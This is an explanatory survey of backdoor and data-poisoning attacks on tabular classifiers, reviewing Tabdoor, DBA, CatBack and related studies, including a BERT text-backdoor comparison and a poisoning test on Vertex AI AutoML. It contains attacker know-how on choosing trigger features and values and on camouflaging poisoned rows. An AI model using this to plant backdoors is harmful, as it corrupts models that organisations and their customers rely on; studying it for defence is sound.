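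### Why correlations matter

Standardising gives every feature an overall variance of 1, but some combinations of features may still vary very little. Take the amount of a loan and its monthly instalment, and suppose that both are standardised and have a correlation of 0.95 within each class. Their covariance matrix is

| | Loan amount | Instalment |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 1 | 0.95 |
| Instalment | 0.95 | 1 |

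The variance is 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 in the direction where both features rise by the same amount. In the direction where one rises as much as the other falls, the variance is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, which gives a standard deviation of 0.224.

Now let the attacker raise the loan amount by one standard deviation and lower the instalment by one. The shift has a length of √2, or 1.414, and in the low-variance direction this amounts to

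1.414 / 0.224 = 6.3 standard deviations

The trigger would give an average borrower a fairly large loan and a fairly small instalment. Neither value is unusual on its own, since almost a third of borrowers are at least one standard deviation from the average on any one feature. If the attacker raised both features instead, the shift would be the same length but only 1.0 standard deviation in that direction, and the poisoned rows would land among many genuine ones.

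An attacker who knows only the marginal distributions sees two features with the same spread and has no reason to move them in opposite directions. The attacker needs joint data to discover the correlation, and a small sample can be misleading. With 60 numerical features and 50 sampled rows, the estimated covariance matrix always has at least 11 directions with no variance, even if the full table varies in all of them. A trigger in one of these directions might put the poisoned rows in the middle of the clean data.

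When applied to an average borrower, the trigger in this example stays within the allowed range of feature values but is far from the training distribution. That distance is why a theory that considers only effectiveness favours the trigger, and also why a bank that checks loan amounts against instalments would detect it.

### Important and unimportant features

Feature importance measures how much a model's predictions depend on one input feature. An important feature could make a good trigger because the model already relies on it and so may learn a new rule about it quickly. But the feature also carries real evidence about the label, which may work against the backdoor.

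In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) found that unimportant features worked better. They studied federated learning and divided a trigger among several dishonest participants. One of their datasets, from the American lending platform Lending Club, had 91 features and nine possible loan statuses. Three attackers each altered two of these features, using the out-of-bounds values mentioned earlier.

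Xie and colleagues ranked the features by importance, using their weights in the first node of a decision tree that imitated the clean model. They then compared a trigger made of the six unimportant features with one made of six important ones. Twenty training rounds after the attack, the success rate was still 86 per cent for the unimportant-feature trigger and zero for the other. In images, a patch in the middle, where the object usually is, likewise worked less well than one near the edge.

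In *Tabdoor*, the source of the out-of-bounds formula given earlier, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) tested the question much more widely. They computed feature importance scores with five surrogate models (four based on decision trees and one neural network, TabNet), training each model three times and averaging the scores. They then tested every numerical feature in turn as an out-of-bounds trigger against three neural networks.

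| Dataset | Numerical features tested | Link between importance and success |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Cover Type | 10 | No consistent link |
| HIGGS | 28 | Clear and positive for all three networks |
| Lending Club | 60 | No apparent link |
| Synthetic data | 10 | Clear and positive |

In the synthetic data, five features helped predict the label and five were noise, but all ten had similar distributions. The positive link between importance and attack success there is therefore good evidence that importance itself can help an attack. On Lending Club, the less important features often made better triggers than the most important ones against two of the networks, which agrees with Xie and colleagues. But the pattern disappeared when Pleiter and colleagues looked at all 60 features. They point out that the earlier claim rested on two data points.

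The important features also differed between the two studies. Those in Xie and colleagues' trigger included the outstanding principal and the size of the latest payment, which are known only after the loan is made. The target label was a rare status for fully repaid loans. An extremely high outstanding principal contradicts that label, so the trigger had to overcome strong evidence against it. Pleiter and colleagues excluded information unavailable to investors before the loan was issued. Their most important features were the platform's credit grade, its sub-grade and the interest rate.

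The unimportant features in the earlier study were counts of events such as bankruptcies, tax liens and seriously overdue accounts. Most borrowers probably have none, while the trigger values ranged from 10 to 100. A poisoned row with 100 tax liens is very far from the clean data. The advantage may therefore have come as much from the distribution of these features as from their low importance.

The experiments measured success differently too. Xie and colleagues attacked a shared model once, then measured how long the backdoor lasted while honest participants kept training the model. Honest training repeatedly adjusts the parameters that handle important features, which may be why it erased the trigger that used those features first. Pleiter and colleagues kept the poisoned rows in the training set throughout, so their model never went through a period of clean training that could have erased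 the backdoor.

Importance scores are uncertain when features overlap. Among the five surrogates, XGBoost assigned 52 per cent of total importance on Lending Club to the credit grade, while LightGBM, which also combines many decision trees, assigned it 0.6 per cent and ranked it 46th. The data also includes a sub-grade, which is a finer division of the grade, so a model can rely on one and make little use of the other. Averaging scores over several models reduces this problem, but an attacker who relies on a single surrogate might easily misjudge which features the victim's model uses.

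### The shape of a feature's distribution

Pleiter and colleagues found that features with a tall, narrow distribution made better triggers than those with values spread evenly over their range. The contrast was sharpest on HIGGS, a dataset of simulated particle collisions. One network reached almost 100 per cent attack success with a trigger on a mass called m_bb and a poisoning rate of 0.005 per cent, or about 20 rows. The same network had not learned the backdoor even with twenty times as many poisoned rows when the trigger was on the angle of a particle jet.

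Their formula for the trigger value helps to explain this. In an evenly distributed feature, the standard deviation is 0.289 times the range. A value a tenth of the range above the maximum is 0.6 ranges from the average, or

0.6 / 0.289 = 2.1 standard deviations

In a bell-shaped feature with 100,000 rows, the largest value is typically about 4.4 standard deviations above the average, so the same formula puts the trigger at about 5.3 standard deviations. A long tail moves the trigger even further from the average. The most common value of m_bb is 0.877, while the formula gives a trigger value of 10.757.

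It also matters how common the values near the trigger are. When a feature is evenly distributed, genuine rows are as common at the edge of its range as anywhere else, so a trigger there lies close to many of them. In the forest data, "aspect" (the compass direction a slope faces) is a more extreme case, because its values are concentrated at both ends of the range. At low poisoning rates, a trigger on this feature had almost no success against one of the networks. Pleiter and colleagues suspect that the network could not distinguish the trigger value from the frequent values next to it.

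On HIGGS, the effects of a feature's importance and the shape of its distribution are hard to separate. The mass is important and narrowly distributed, while the angle is unimportant and evenly distributed, so either property could explain the gap between them.

The choice of feature made little difference once the attacker could poison enough rows. At a poisoning rate of 3 per cent, even the least effective feature gave success rates close to 100 per cent for all three networks. An attacker with that much access could therefore choose a feature that is easy to falsify or unlikely to attract attention.

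### Using one, two or three features

An attacker can also spread the trigger over several features. Pleiter and colleagues compared out-of-bounds triggers made of one, two and three important features. Triggers with more features generally needed fewer poisoned rows, but the gain was small. It was largest for the SAINT and FT-Transformer networks on the forest data. The gain faded above a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, because almost every attack was already succeeding. The exception was SAINT on the forest data, where a one-feature trigger did not reliably exceed 99 per cent success even at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent.

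Pleiter and colleagues explain the small gain by the fact that a single column in a table is informative by itself, whereas much of the information in an image lies in the relation between pixels. Correlation may be another reason. If an attacker raises k standardised features by a standard deviations each, and every pair has a correlation of c, the total shift in standard deviations is

a × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × c))

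Three uncorrelated features give a shift of 1.73a, but with a correlation of 0.95 the shift is only 1.02a, hardly more than for one feature. The trigger for Lending Club consisted of the grade, the sub-grade and the interest rate, which largely measure the same thing. Borrowers already vary a lot in the direction that raises all three together. Pleiter and colleagues and Xie and colleagues set every feature in these triggers above its maximum, so neither group tried raising one feature and lowering another.

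At extremely low poisoning rates, one-feature triggers sometimes appeared to work better than three-feature triggers on Lending Club and, to a lesser extent, on HIGGS. This was mostly because, with only two classes, a clean model's ordinary mistakes can count as successful attacks. Changing one feature left many of these mistakes in place, while changing three pushed the clean model away from the target class and removed some of them. Larger triggers worked better once the model began to learn the backdoor.

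The victim's model also affected the results. FT-Transformer was the easiest to attack at most poisoning rates, and SAINT was the hardest. SAINT compares each row with other rows in the same batch, which can help it cope with noisy values. When Pleiter and colleagues removed this mechanism, attacks on the forest data succeeded more often at the same poisoning rate, and the model's ordinary accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

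### Adding a shift and overwriting a value

The theory describes a trigger that adds the same amount to every row, while the attacks by Xie et al. and Pleiter et al. replace the original value with a fixed one. In the loan table, applicants 4 and 10 have spent 3 and 20 years in their jobs. Adding 17 years gives 20 and 37, so they still differ by 17 years. Overwriting both values with 20 means the model needs to recognise only one value.

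The theorems therefore do not apply directly to these attacks, but the reasoning about overlap does. No clean row contains an out-of-bounds value, so there is no overlap, whichever feature the attacker uses. An ideal model with enough data would learn all such triggers equally well. This fits the finding that the choice of feature hardly mattered at a poisoning rate of 3 per cent. The large differences between features appeared at rates of a few thousandths or hundredths of a per cent, and Wang and colleagues leave the question open at those rates.

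The advantage of narrow distributions also loosely agrees with the theory, since distance from the clean data matters in both cases, but the reason may be different. A decision tree can separate the largest genuine value from a trigger just above it with a single test. The three networks that Pleiter and colleagues attacked probably respond more gradually to changes in a value, so an attacker with only a few poisoned rows needs a wider gap.

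A feature's importance is a less reliable guide to how well it works as a trigger. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, the best trigger used the feature that carried no information about the class, while Pleiter and colleagues found on synthetic data that informative features worked better. Overwriting may account for part of the difference. Overwriting an informative feature removes evidence for the row's true label, which leaves less evidence against the target label. Adding a constant preserves more of that evidence. The new value can also count against the target label, as the high outstanding principal did in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. An attacker would then want a feature whose original value supports the true label but whose trigger value does not, and a general importance score cannot identify one.

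The attack by Tajalli and colleagues is closer to the theory. It adds the same shift to every poisoned row, then clips the results to keep each feature within its valid range. Clipping makes the shift uneven, because a row near the top of a range moves less than one in the middle. For example, if the shift adds 10 years to an applicant's time in the job and the longest time in the table is 20 years, an applicant with 3 years moves to 13, but one with 20 years stays at 20.

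## Setting trigger values inside the observed range

After choosing the trigger features, an attacker has to give each one a value. *Tabdoor* (Pleiter et al., 2023) compared values just outside a feature's range with five kinds of value inside it. Values inside the range are harder to spot, but most of the five kinds require more poisoned rows.

### Six rules for one column

The "years in current job" column of the loan table illustrates all six rules. Its values run from 1 to 20, so the out-of-bounds formula given earlier puts the trigger at

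20 + 0.1 × 19 = 21.9

| Rule | Trigger value | Clean rows with this value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum plus a tenth of the range | 21.9 | 0 |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 |
| Maximum | 20 | 4 |
| Mean | 9 | 0 |
| Median | 3 | 2 |
| Mode (the most frequent value) | 1 or 20 | 4 |

The last five rules give values within the observed range, although the mean may not occur in any row. The extremes are also the most common values in this tiny table, but they are usually rare in a long numerical column.

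Pleiter and colleagues used the mode as the trigger value in their main in-bounds attack because their intuition was that the most common values are the hardest to discover. The first version of the paper lists the values, some of which appear here.

| Dataset | Feature | Out-of-bounds value | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Cover Type | Elevation (metres) | 4,057 | 2,968 |
| Forest Cover Type | Distance to roads (metres) | 7,828 | 150 |
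| Forest Cover Type | Distance to fire points (metres) | 7,890 | 618 |
| Lending Club | Credit grade (as a number) | 8 | 2 |
| Lending Club | Sub-grade (as a number) | 39 | 10 |
| Lending Club | Interest rate (per cent) | 34.089 | 10.99 |

The out-of-bounds trigger puts a forest plot higher than any in the data and gives a loan a grade that does not exist. Researchers still use such conspicuous triggers to test whether a model is vulnerable. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies networks that base each prediction on labelled rows supplied with the query. The attacker poisons some of those rows by setting the chosen features to 10 standard deviations above their averages. A second version adds between 0.25 and 8 standard deviations to the existing values, and at the lower end most rows would stay within the normal range.

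### Why the trigger has three features

A single common value would make a poor trigger because many clean rows already contain it. Pleiter and colleagues therefore combined values from the three features at the top of their importance ranking and checked for clean rows with the same combination.

With finely graded numerical features, a combination of modes will often pass this check. Suppose that the most frequent value in each of three columns occurs in 0.5 per cent of rows. If the columns were independent, the combination would have a probability of

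0.005 × 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000000125

and one would expect it in 0.07 rows of a table with 581,000. Categories are different. The three values in the earlier example, with frequencies of 40, 30 and 20 per cent, would occur together in 2.4 per cent of rows if they were independent, so an attacker who simply took the most common categories would probably have to look for another combination.

The Lending Club features are far from independent. Each grade has five sub-grades, so grade 2 and sub-grade 10 appear to describe the same loans, those graded B5. If so, the check implies that no B5 loan in the clean data had an interest rate of 10.99 per cent. This may well be due to pricing rather than chance, since the platform bases its rates on credit ratings. The trigger would then be an implausible combination, like the 22-year-old with 20 years in a job, and anyone who compared interest rates with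 sub-grades could find every poisoned row, even though each value is the most common one in its column.

### Results on four datasets

The revised paper reports in-bounds attacks on four real datasets. The last column below gives the accuracy of the three neural networks (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer) without poisoning.

| Dataset | Rows | Classes | Accuracy without poisoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
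| Forest Cover Type | 581,000 | 7 | 94–96 |
| HIGGS | 11 million | 2 | 77–79 |
| Lending Club | 589,000 | 2 | 66–67 |
| Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS) | 100,000 | 3 | 98–99 |

Pleiter and colleagues used dirty-label attacks and averaged the results over five training runs. Clean accuracy hardly changed in most experiments, but the success rates depended heavily on the rule for choosing trigger values.

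| Trigger values | Poisoning rate for a success rate of about 100 per cent |
|---|---|
| Minimum | Up to 0.4 per cent, the best result overall |
| Maximum | Up to 0.4 per cent, slightly behind the minimum |
| Median or mode | Up to 3 per cent in most cases |
| Mean | Worst of the five |

The main exception was SAINT on SDSS, where the mode trigger succeeded 90 per cent of the time on average, and 96 per cent in the best run, at a poisoning rate of 3 per cent. Pleiter and colleagues suspect that the size of the network and the small dataset caused this, perhaps along with the number of classes. SDSS has about a sixth as many rows as the forest data, so the same poisoning rate produces about a sixth as many poisoned rows.

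Success rates also vary considerably between runs, which the averages don't show. On Lending Club, according to the first version, the mode trigger's success rate against SAINT ranged from 66 to 100 per cent at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent. Against TabNet, it ranged from 84 to 100 per cent at a poisoning rate of 2 per cent. An attacker usually gets only one attempt and cannot choose the training run in which the trigger works best.

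The attack also worked on other kinds of model. Against XGBoost, the mode trigger reached a 100 per cent success rate at very low poisoning rates. It was less reliable against DeepFM, a neural network that models interactions between features. With 3 per cent of the Lending Club data poisoned, five runs gave success rates of 81, 99, 95, 98 and 92 per cent. Tajalli and colleagues later compared the attack with their own and found it much less effective, particularly on more complex datasets.

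The advantage of extreme values fits the earlier finding that distance from the clean data helps. A feature's minimum has other values only above it, and usually few rows nearby. Setting three features to their minimums at once can also move a row into a region with almost no other data. The poor result for the mean is harder to explain, because the median, which also lies among ordinary values, did better.

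### The cost of common values

Common trigger values require more poisoned rows because clean rows also contain them, often with a different label. Suppose a table has 100,000 clean rows. Each of three trigger values occurs in 20,000 of them and each pair in 4,000, but no clean row has all three. Half of the clean rows belong to the target class, as do half of those with any one trigger value and half of those with any pair. The attacker adds either 1,000 or 3,000 poisoned rows.

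| Rows that contain | Clean rows | In the target class, before poisoning | With 1,000 poisoned rows | With 3,000 poisoned rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the values | 20,000 | 50% | 52% | 57% |
| Two of the values | 4,000 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| All three values | 0 | – | 100% | 100% |
| An out-of-bounds value | 0 | – | 100% | 100% |

A model that linked any one of the common values to the target class would misclassify thousands of clean rows, so it has to learn that only the three values together indicate that class. Pleiter and colleagues explain the higher poisoning rate the same way. A trigger that uses an out-of-bounds value needs only one feature.

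On HIGGS, the mode trigger needed up to 100 times the poisoning rate of the out-of-bounds trigger to get close to a 100 per cent attack success rate. Some models learn a combination of three values more easily than others. A decision tree can test one feature after another until only the poisoned rows remain, which may be why XGBoost needed so little poison. Neural networks adjust their parameters gradually, and the weak signal from each separate value probably gives them less to learn from.

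The extra rows can also make the attack more visible. On the forest data, which has about 372,000 training rows, a poisoning rate of 0.4 per cent amounts to roughly 1,500 rows and a rate of 3 per cent to over 11,000. If the most frequent elevation originally occurred in 0.5 per cent of rows, adding 3 per cent more would raise its share to

(0.005 + 0.03) / 1.03 = 3.4 per cent

or about seven times the original. This would show up as a spike in a simple chart of the column. A category that already covered 20 per cent of rows would rise only to 22 per cent. The mode is therefore good camouflage in a column with a few frequent values, but less so in a finely graded one, where even the most frequent value may be fairly rare. An attacker who used the minimum would need fewer rows, but those rows would sit at the end of the range, where people tend to look for errors.

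### When the clean model already gives the attacker's answer

Another complication with HIGGS is that models trained without any poison predicted the target class for nearly 90 per cent of the test set when it carried the mode trigger. Pleiter and colleagues give this figure only in the first version of the paper, but they still say in the revision that the trigger has this effect in most cases.

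Ordinary errors cannot account for a rate that high. The clean networks misclassify 21 to 23 per cent of HIGGS rows, and the two classes are nearly equal in size. If the trigger had no effect, a clean model would predict the target class for roughly a fifth of the rows from the other class, and for about half of all rows. The trigger sets three masses, which are among the most important features, to their most common values. Those values evidently look typical of the target class, so a clean model predicts that class because of patterns it learned from unpoisoned data.

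The success rate of a poisoned model therefore reflects both the poisoning and the trigger values themselves. Leaving out test rows whose true label is already the target class, as recommended earlier, does not separate the two effects. Suppose a bank tests two triggers on 1,000 customers who all defaulted (the numbers are invented).

| Defaulters for whom the model predicts "repaid" | Impossible income | Three common values |
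|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger | 220 | 220 |
| Clean model, with the trigger | 220 | 900 |
| Poisoned model, with the trigger | 990 | 990 |
| Added by the poisoning | 770 | 90 |

Both attacks have a success rate of 99 per cent. Poisoning raised the rate by 77 percentage points with the impossible income, but by only 9 with the common values. Even a model trained on clean data would approve 900 of the 1,000 defaulters when their records contained the common values. An attacker could therefore use that trigger without poisoning the data, and the bank would gain little by finding and deleting the poisoned rows and retraining.

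Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, propose reporting this difference as a separate measure:

attack success rate difference = | success rate on the poisoned model − success rate on the clean model |

Both models receive the same triggered inputs. The formula ignores the sign, so a poisoned model that gave the attacker's answer *less* often than the clean one would also get a positive score. Keeping the sign is safer.

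Shen and colleagues tested backdoors in text classifiers, where some attackers use a writing style or sentence structure as the trigger because an inserted word would stand out. These are some of their results, in per cent, for BERT, a widely used language model.

| Trigger | Task | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | Sentiment | 9 | 100 | 91 |
| Sentence structure | Sentiment | 25 | 98 | 73 |
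| Poetic style | Sentiment | 79 | 93 | 14 |
| Poetic style | Hate speech | 89 | 90 | 1 |

All four success rates are high, but in the hate-speech test, poisoning added almost nothing. Shen and colleagues give two reasons why clean models fail on restyled text. Some of it is unlike anything in the training data (21 per cent of the poetic sentiment examples, by their estimate), and rewriting sometimes changes the meaning, so that the attacker's label becomes the correct one. The second problem can also arise in tabular data. An attacker who replaces a defaulter's income and credit grade with those of a safe borrower may have described someone who would repay.

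The same problem occurs with images when the attacker optimises the trigger to look like the target class. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports that four such triggers had success rates of 41 to 76 per cent on a clean classifier and 82 to 97 per cent after the attacker poisoned 1 per cent of the data. Poisoning added 34 percentage points on average, so more than half of the final success rate came from the trigger alone.

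A small difference does not always mean a weak backdoor, though. In the bank example, the common values left only 100 defaulters for the backdoor to win over, and it won 90 of them. Dividing the gain by the room for improvement takes account of this:

(poisoned rate − clean rate) / (1 − clean rate)

The ratio is 90 per cent for the common values and 99 per cent for the impossible income, but it becomes unstable when the clean rate is close to 1, because a few test rows can then change it a lot. Reporting both success rates lets readers calculate either measure.

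For *Tabdoor*, the baseline matters most on the two-class datasets. The forest results are more convincing because the target is one of seven classes and makes up only 1.6 per cent of the training rows, so a clean model should seldom predict it by mistake. The comparison between the five rules also relies on raw success rates. On Lending Club, the minimum grade, sub-grade and interest rate would describe the platform's safest loans, assuming the numbering starts with grade A. If the target class was "good investment", a clean model would probably predict it for most rows with these values anyway. The baseline problem could be worse in a variant designed to evade a defence, where Pleiter and colleagues take the mode from target-class rows only.

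### The clean-label experiment

Pleiter and colleagues also tried a clean-label attack in which the trigger was one feature with an out-of-bounds value. They used only one feature so that they could compare the result directly with the equivalent dirty-label attack.

The attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in most experiments. On the forest data, TabNet learned the dirty-label backdoor from 37 poisoned rows, while the clean-label version needed 121. On HIGGS and Lending Club, the clean-label attack needed twice the poisoning rate for roughly the same success. If that rate is a share of the target class, as it is for the forest data, both attacks altered about the same number of rows, because the target class makes up around half of each dataset.

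SAINT again resisted the attack on the forest data, where the success rate did not exceed 75 per cent even when every training row in the target class carried the trigger. Its clean accuracy began to fall once more than half of these rows were poisoned, probably because too few unaltered examples remained for it to learn the class. The success rate also rose slowly for XGBoost, reaching 83 per cent when 40 per cent of the target class was poisoned.

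These results do not show that a clean-label attack would work with in-bounds values. The out-of-bounds value occurs only in target-class rows, so the training data contains no counterexamples. Common values would occur in every class, and the model would have to learn the combination of trigger values from rows whose other features already predict their label.

On the forest data, the dirty-label attack with mode values reached an average success rate of 100 per cent against TabNet at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, or about 3,700 rows. If a clean-label version also needed three times as many rows, the attacker would have to alter about 11,000 rows of a class that has only 6,075. The requirement could be lower, since the dirty-label attack might have succeeded with fewer than 3,700 rows and the factor of three comes from a different trigger.

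## Triggers optimised over numerical and categorical columns

Tajalli and colleagues' attack, CatBack, selects the trigger's features and their values together, whereas all the attacks on tables in the previous section fix the features first and then set each value by a simple rule. An optimisation procedure searches for one shift per column, and any column whose shift ends up at zero is not part of the trigger. The search includes categorical columns such as housing, which earlier attacks on tables mostly did not alter.

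### Turning categories into numbers

The search relies on gradients, which show how much a neural network's output would change if each input rose slightly. Unlike an age, a categorical value such as "rents" cannot rise slightly. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* describes this as a basic difficulty with tables, because existing optimisation procedures cannot deal with categorical features directly.

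Tajalli and colleagues get round it by giving each category a number based on its frequency. If a category occurs c times and the most common category in the same column occurs c_max times, its code is

r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1)

The most common category always gets 0, and a category that occurs only once gets 1. The table below applies the formula to housing in the ten clean rows of the loan table, then adds a shift of 0.25 to each code.

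| Housing | Clean rows | Code | Code after the shift | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents | 5 | 0 | 0.25 | Owns |
| Owns | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Owns |
| With family | 1 | 1 | 1 (the maximum) | With family |

The same shift changes renters to owners and leaves everyone else's category unchanged. If two categories are equally common, the formula gives them the same code, so the attacker adds a small offset to one of them. In the paper's example, categories with counts of 50, 50, 30 and 20 receive the codes 0, 0.01, 0.41 and 0.61.

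The codes reflect frequency, not meaning, so "owns" is closer to "rents" than to "with family" only because of the counts. In a column where one category covers 90,000 rows and the others at most 1,000 each, all the others have codes of about 0.99 or more. A shift must then be almost 0.5 to move any row out of the most common category, but a tiny shift can move a row from one rare category to another.

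Tajalli and colleagues compared their encoding with two standard ones on unpoisoned data, because a poor encoding would produce a poor surrogate. Across three datasets and four models, its accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of the better standard encoding's in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was the FT-Transformer network on Bank Marketing, where accuracy was 82 per cent instead of 87.

### Searching for the shift

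The attacker trains a surrogate on the converted table and sets aside the rows that already belong to the target class. The search starts with a shift δ of zero and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the average loss over the remaining rows. For one row x, the altered row and its loss are

x̂ = clip(x + δ)

loss = −log f_t(x̂) + β × ‖x̂ − m‖₁ + λ × ‖x̂ − m‖₂²

As before, clipping keeps each value within its column's observed range. The first term of the loss falls as f_t, the surrogate's confidence in the target class, rises. The other two terms measure how far the row is from m, the mode of the dataset, which lists the most common value in each column. One adds up the distances from those values, and the other adds up their squares, so that a single large distance counts heavily. The weights β and λ were both 0.1 in all experiments.

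Housing shows how the terms compete. Suppose that a neural surrogate gives renters a 20 per cent chance of repaying and owners a 90 per cent chance. Turning a renter into an owner lowers the first term from 1.61 to 0.11. It also takes the row 0.25 away from the most common category, which costs

0.1 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25² = 0.03

The gain is about fifty times the penalty. Since the codes run from 0 to 1, a categorical column can add at most 0.2 to the loss, so the penalty for moving away from common values only weakly constrains the trigger wherever a category strongly affects the prediction.

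Tajalli and colleagues describe the distance terms as a way to limit how many features change and by how much. The formula instead measures how far the altered row is from the mode, regardless of the original row. For an applicant who lives with family, leaving the housing column alone would add 0.2 to the loss, while changing it to "rents" would add nothing. The terms can therefore favour changing a column even when the change doesn't otherwise help the attack.

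They also treat each column separately. In the loan table, no age is more common than 22 and no length of service is more common than 20 years, so a trigger that combines the two can match the mode of each column exactly, even though the combination is impossible. CatBack's triggers are in-bounds by design, but its loss has no term that keeps them in-distribution.

### Returning to a valid table

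After the search, the attacker rounds each categorical code to the nearest one in a lookup table and converts it back into a category. The attacker then applies the shift to randomly chosen rows, changes their labels to the target class and releases the table in its original format. The victim never sees the attacker's codes, and in the experiments the victim's software replaced the categories with its own whole numbers. A shift that was constant on the attacker's scale was therefore not constant on the victim's.

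Rounding guarantees a valid category in each column, but the row as a whole can still be invalid. Forest Cover Type has a separate yes-or-no column for each soil type, and the method handles each column separately, so it could give a plot two soil types or none. The paper describes rounding only for categories. A shift of 2.4 years would turn 3 years in a job into 5.4. If every genuine entry is a whole number, a search for decimals would find the poisoned rows unless the attacker rounded the numerical values too.

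The attacker needs the dataset at almost every stage, but the surrogate only for the search itself.

| Step | Needed from the dataset | Surrogate needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Convert categories to numbers | Frequency of each category | No |
| Train the surrogate | Labelled rows | – |
| Search for the shift | Rows outside the target class, modes and ranges | Yes |
| Clip and round | Ranges and valid categories | No |
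| Poison the table | Rows the attacker can alter and relabel | No |
| Use the trigger later | The shift, the ranges and the category codes | No |

A tenth of the rows was enough for the attack on large tables but was less reliable on small ones. A shift can also involve columns that a loan applicant cannot change, and the search has no term to account for this.

### Results on five datasets

Tajalli and colleagues tested CatBack on the five datasets listed earlier, with every class in turn as the target and poisoning rates of 1, 2, 5 and 10 per cent. They attacked three neural networks (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer) and XGBoost. Only three of the datasets have categorical columns (7 of 12 in Adult Census Income, 9 of 15 in Bank Marketing and 44 of 54 in Forest Cover Type), so the experiments on the other two test the optimisation but not the encoding.

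At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in 56 of the 60 combinations of dataset, model and target class. All four exceptions were on the two small datasets. One of them, a success rate of 10.00 per cent for SAINT on Bank Marketing, may be a misprint for 100.0, since the success rate was 100 per cent at each of the next three poisoning rates. Clean accuracy generally stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model.

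Raising the poisoning rate did not always raise the attack's success rate. On Adult Census Income, with high earners as the target class, the success rate against SAINT was 92 per cent at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, 93 at 2 per cent, 79 at 5 per cent and 96 at 10 per cent. Against TabNet on Credit Card Fraud, it fell to 86 per cent at the highest poisoning rate. Tajalli and colleagues attribute this drop to how rare fraud is in the dataset, at about 0.2 per cent of the rows. The results table gives one figure per setting and no measure of spread, so a difference of a few points between two settings may be due to chance.

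The XGBoost experiments tested an attacker who does not know the victim's model. XGBoost predicts with decision trees, whose outputs jump between values at fixed thresholds and so provide no useful gradient. The attacker computed the shift on TabNet. On the small datasets, at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, this shift had a higher success rate against XGBoost than against TabNet itself.

| Dataset | Target class | TabNet (%) | XGBoost (%) |
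|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income | 0 | 97.4 | 99.1 |
| Adult Census Income | 1 | 82.6 | 98.5 |
| Bank Marketing | 0 | 91.3 | 93.6 |
| Bank Marketing | 1 | 84.7 | 95.2 |

XGBoost also learned random trigger values almost perfectly, with success rates above 99.7 per cent on both datasets. Because it picks up nearly any unusual pattern, the optimised shift's success on XGBoost is not good evidence that the shift transfers well between models, or that optimising it with TabNet's gradients helped.

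### The test on Vertex AI

Tajalli and colleagues also uploaded poisoned tables to Vertex AI, Google's commercial machine-learning service, whose AutoML tool selects and trains a model for the customer. The attacker does not know which model the service will choose. With 2 per cent of the rows poisoned, the reported success rate was 97 per cent on Bank Marketing, 98 per cent on Adult Census Income and 100 per cent on the three large datasets. Accuracy on clean data stayed within two percentage points of an unpoisoned model's, and was slightly higher on three of the five datasets.

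Google's AutoML gave no warning about the data, so a customer who relied on the service alone would have received a backdoored model. Google's documentation mentions data cleaning and outlier detection, but the company does not publish details of AutoML's defences, so the experiment cannot show which checks the poisoned rows passed or whether any were designed to detect them. The experiment also did not compare the optimised trigger with a random one. Given the results on XGBoost, a cruder attack might have worked as well.

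### Comparison with simpler triggers

Tajalli and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on *Tabdoor*, compared CatBack with the mode values from that paper and with random values inside the observed ranges, all at a poisoning rate of 2 per cent. On the three large datasets, all three methods had success rates of 94 to 100 per cent, too close to the maximum to tell them apart. They differed more on the small datasets.

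| Dataset | Model | Mode values (%) | Random values (%) | CatBack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income | FT-Transformer | 15.2 | 86.8 | 99.6 |
| | SAINT | 17.5 | 87.8 | 93.4 |
| | TabNet | 2.0 | 53.0 | 97.1 |
| | XGBoost | 18.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Bank Marketing | FT-Transformer | 28.8 | 96.0 | 99.9 |
| | SAINT | 78.1 | 95.9 | 100.0 |
| | TabNet | 24.2 | 73.0 | 88.2 |
| | XGBoost | 99.3 | 99.7 | 97.3 |

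The paper highlights advantages of up to 95 points over mode values and 44 over random values, both from TabNet on Adult Census Income. Averaged over the four models, the advantage over random values was 16 points on that dataset and 5 on Bank Marketing.

Trigger size may explain part of this. The random trigger changes 8 per cent of the features, which is roughly one column of Adult Census Income. The mode trigger changes three columns, and CatBack can change all twelve. An experiment in which each method changed the same number of columns would better measure what the optimisation adds.

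The failure of the mode values on Adult Census Income is surprising, because Pleiter and colleagues got them to work on most of their datasets, sometimes with up to 3 per cent of the rows poisoned. A shortage of poisoned rows does not fully explain it. Bank Marketing is a third of the size, so the attacker had only about a third as many poisoned rows, yet the mode values did better there on all four models.

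A more likely explanation is that many genuine people in the census table have the same combination. Two of its five numerical columns record capital gains and capital losses, which are zero for most people. Suppose that the three trigger values occur in 90, 50 and 30 per cent of the rows and are independent. The combination then has a frequency of

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 13.5 per cent

or about 3,500 of the 26,000 training rows, compared with 520 poisoned ones. The target class, high earners, makes up 24 per cent of the table. If the same share applied among the matching rows, the proportion labelled as high earners would be

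(840 + 520) / (3,500 + 520) = 34 per cent

and a model would still have good reason to predict a low income.

XGBoost provides the best evidence for this because it can isolate a rare combination with a few tests. The mode values succeeded against it 99 per cent of the time on Bank Marketing but 19 per cent of the time on the census data, which suggests that the census data offered no rare combination to isolate. All four success rates on the census data were also below 24 per cent, the share of high earners in the table. The trigger may thus have made high earners look like low earners, as one would expect of values typical of the majority.

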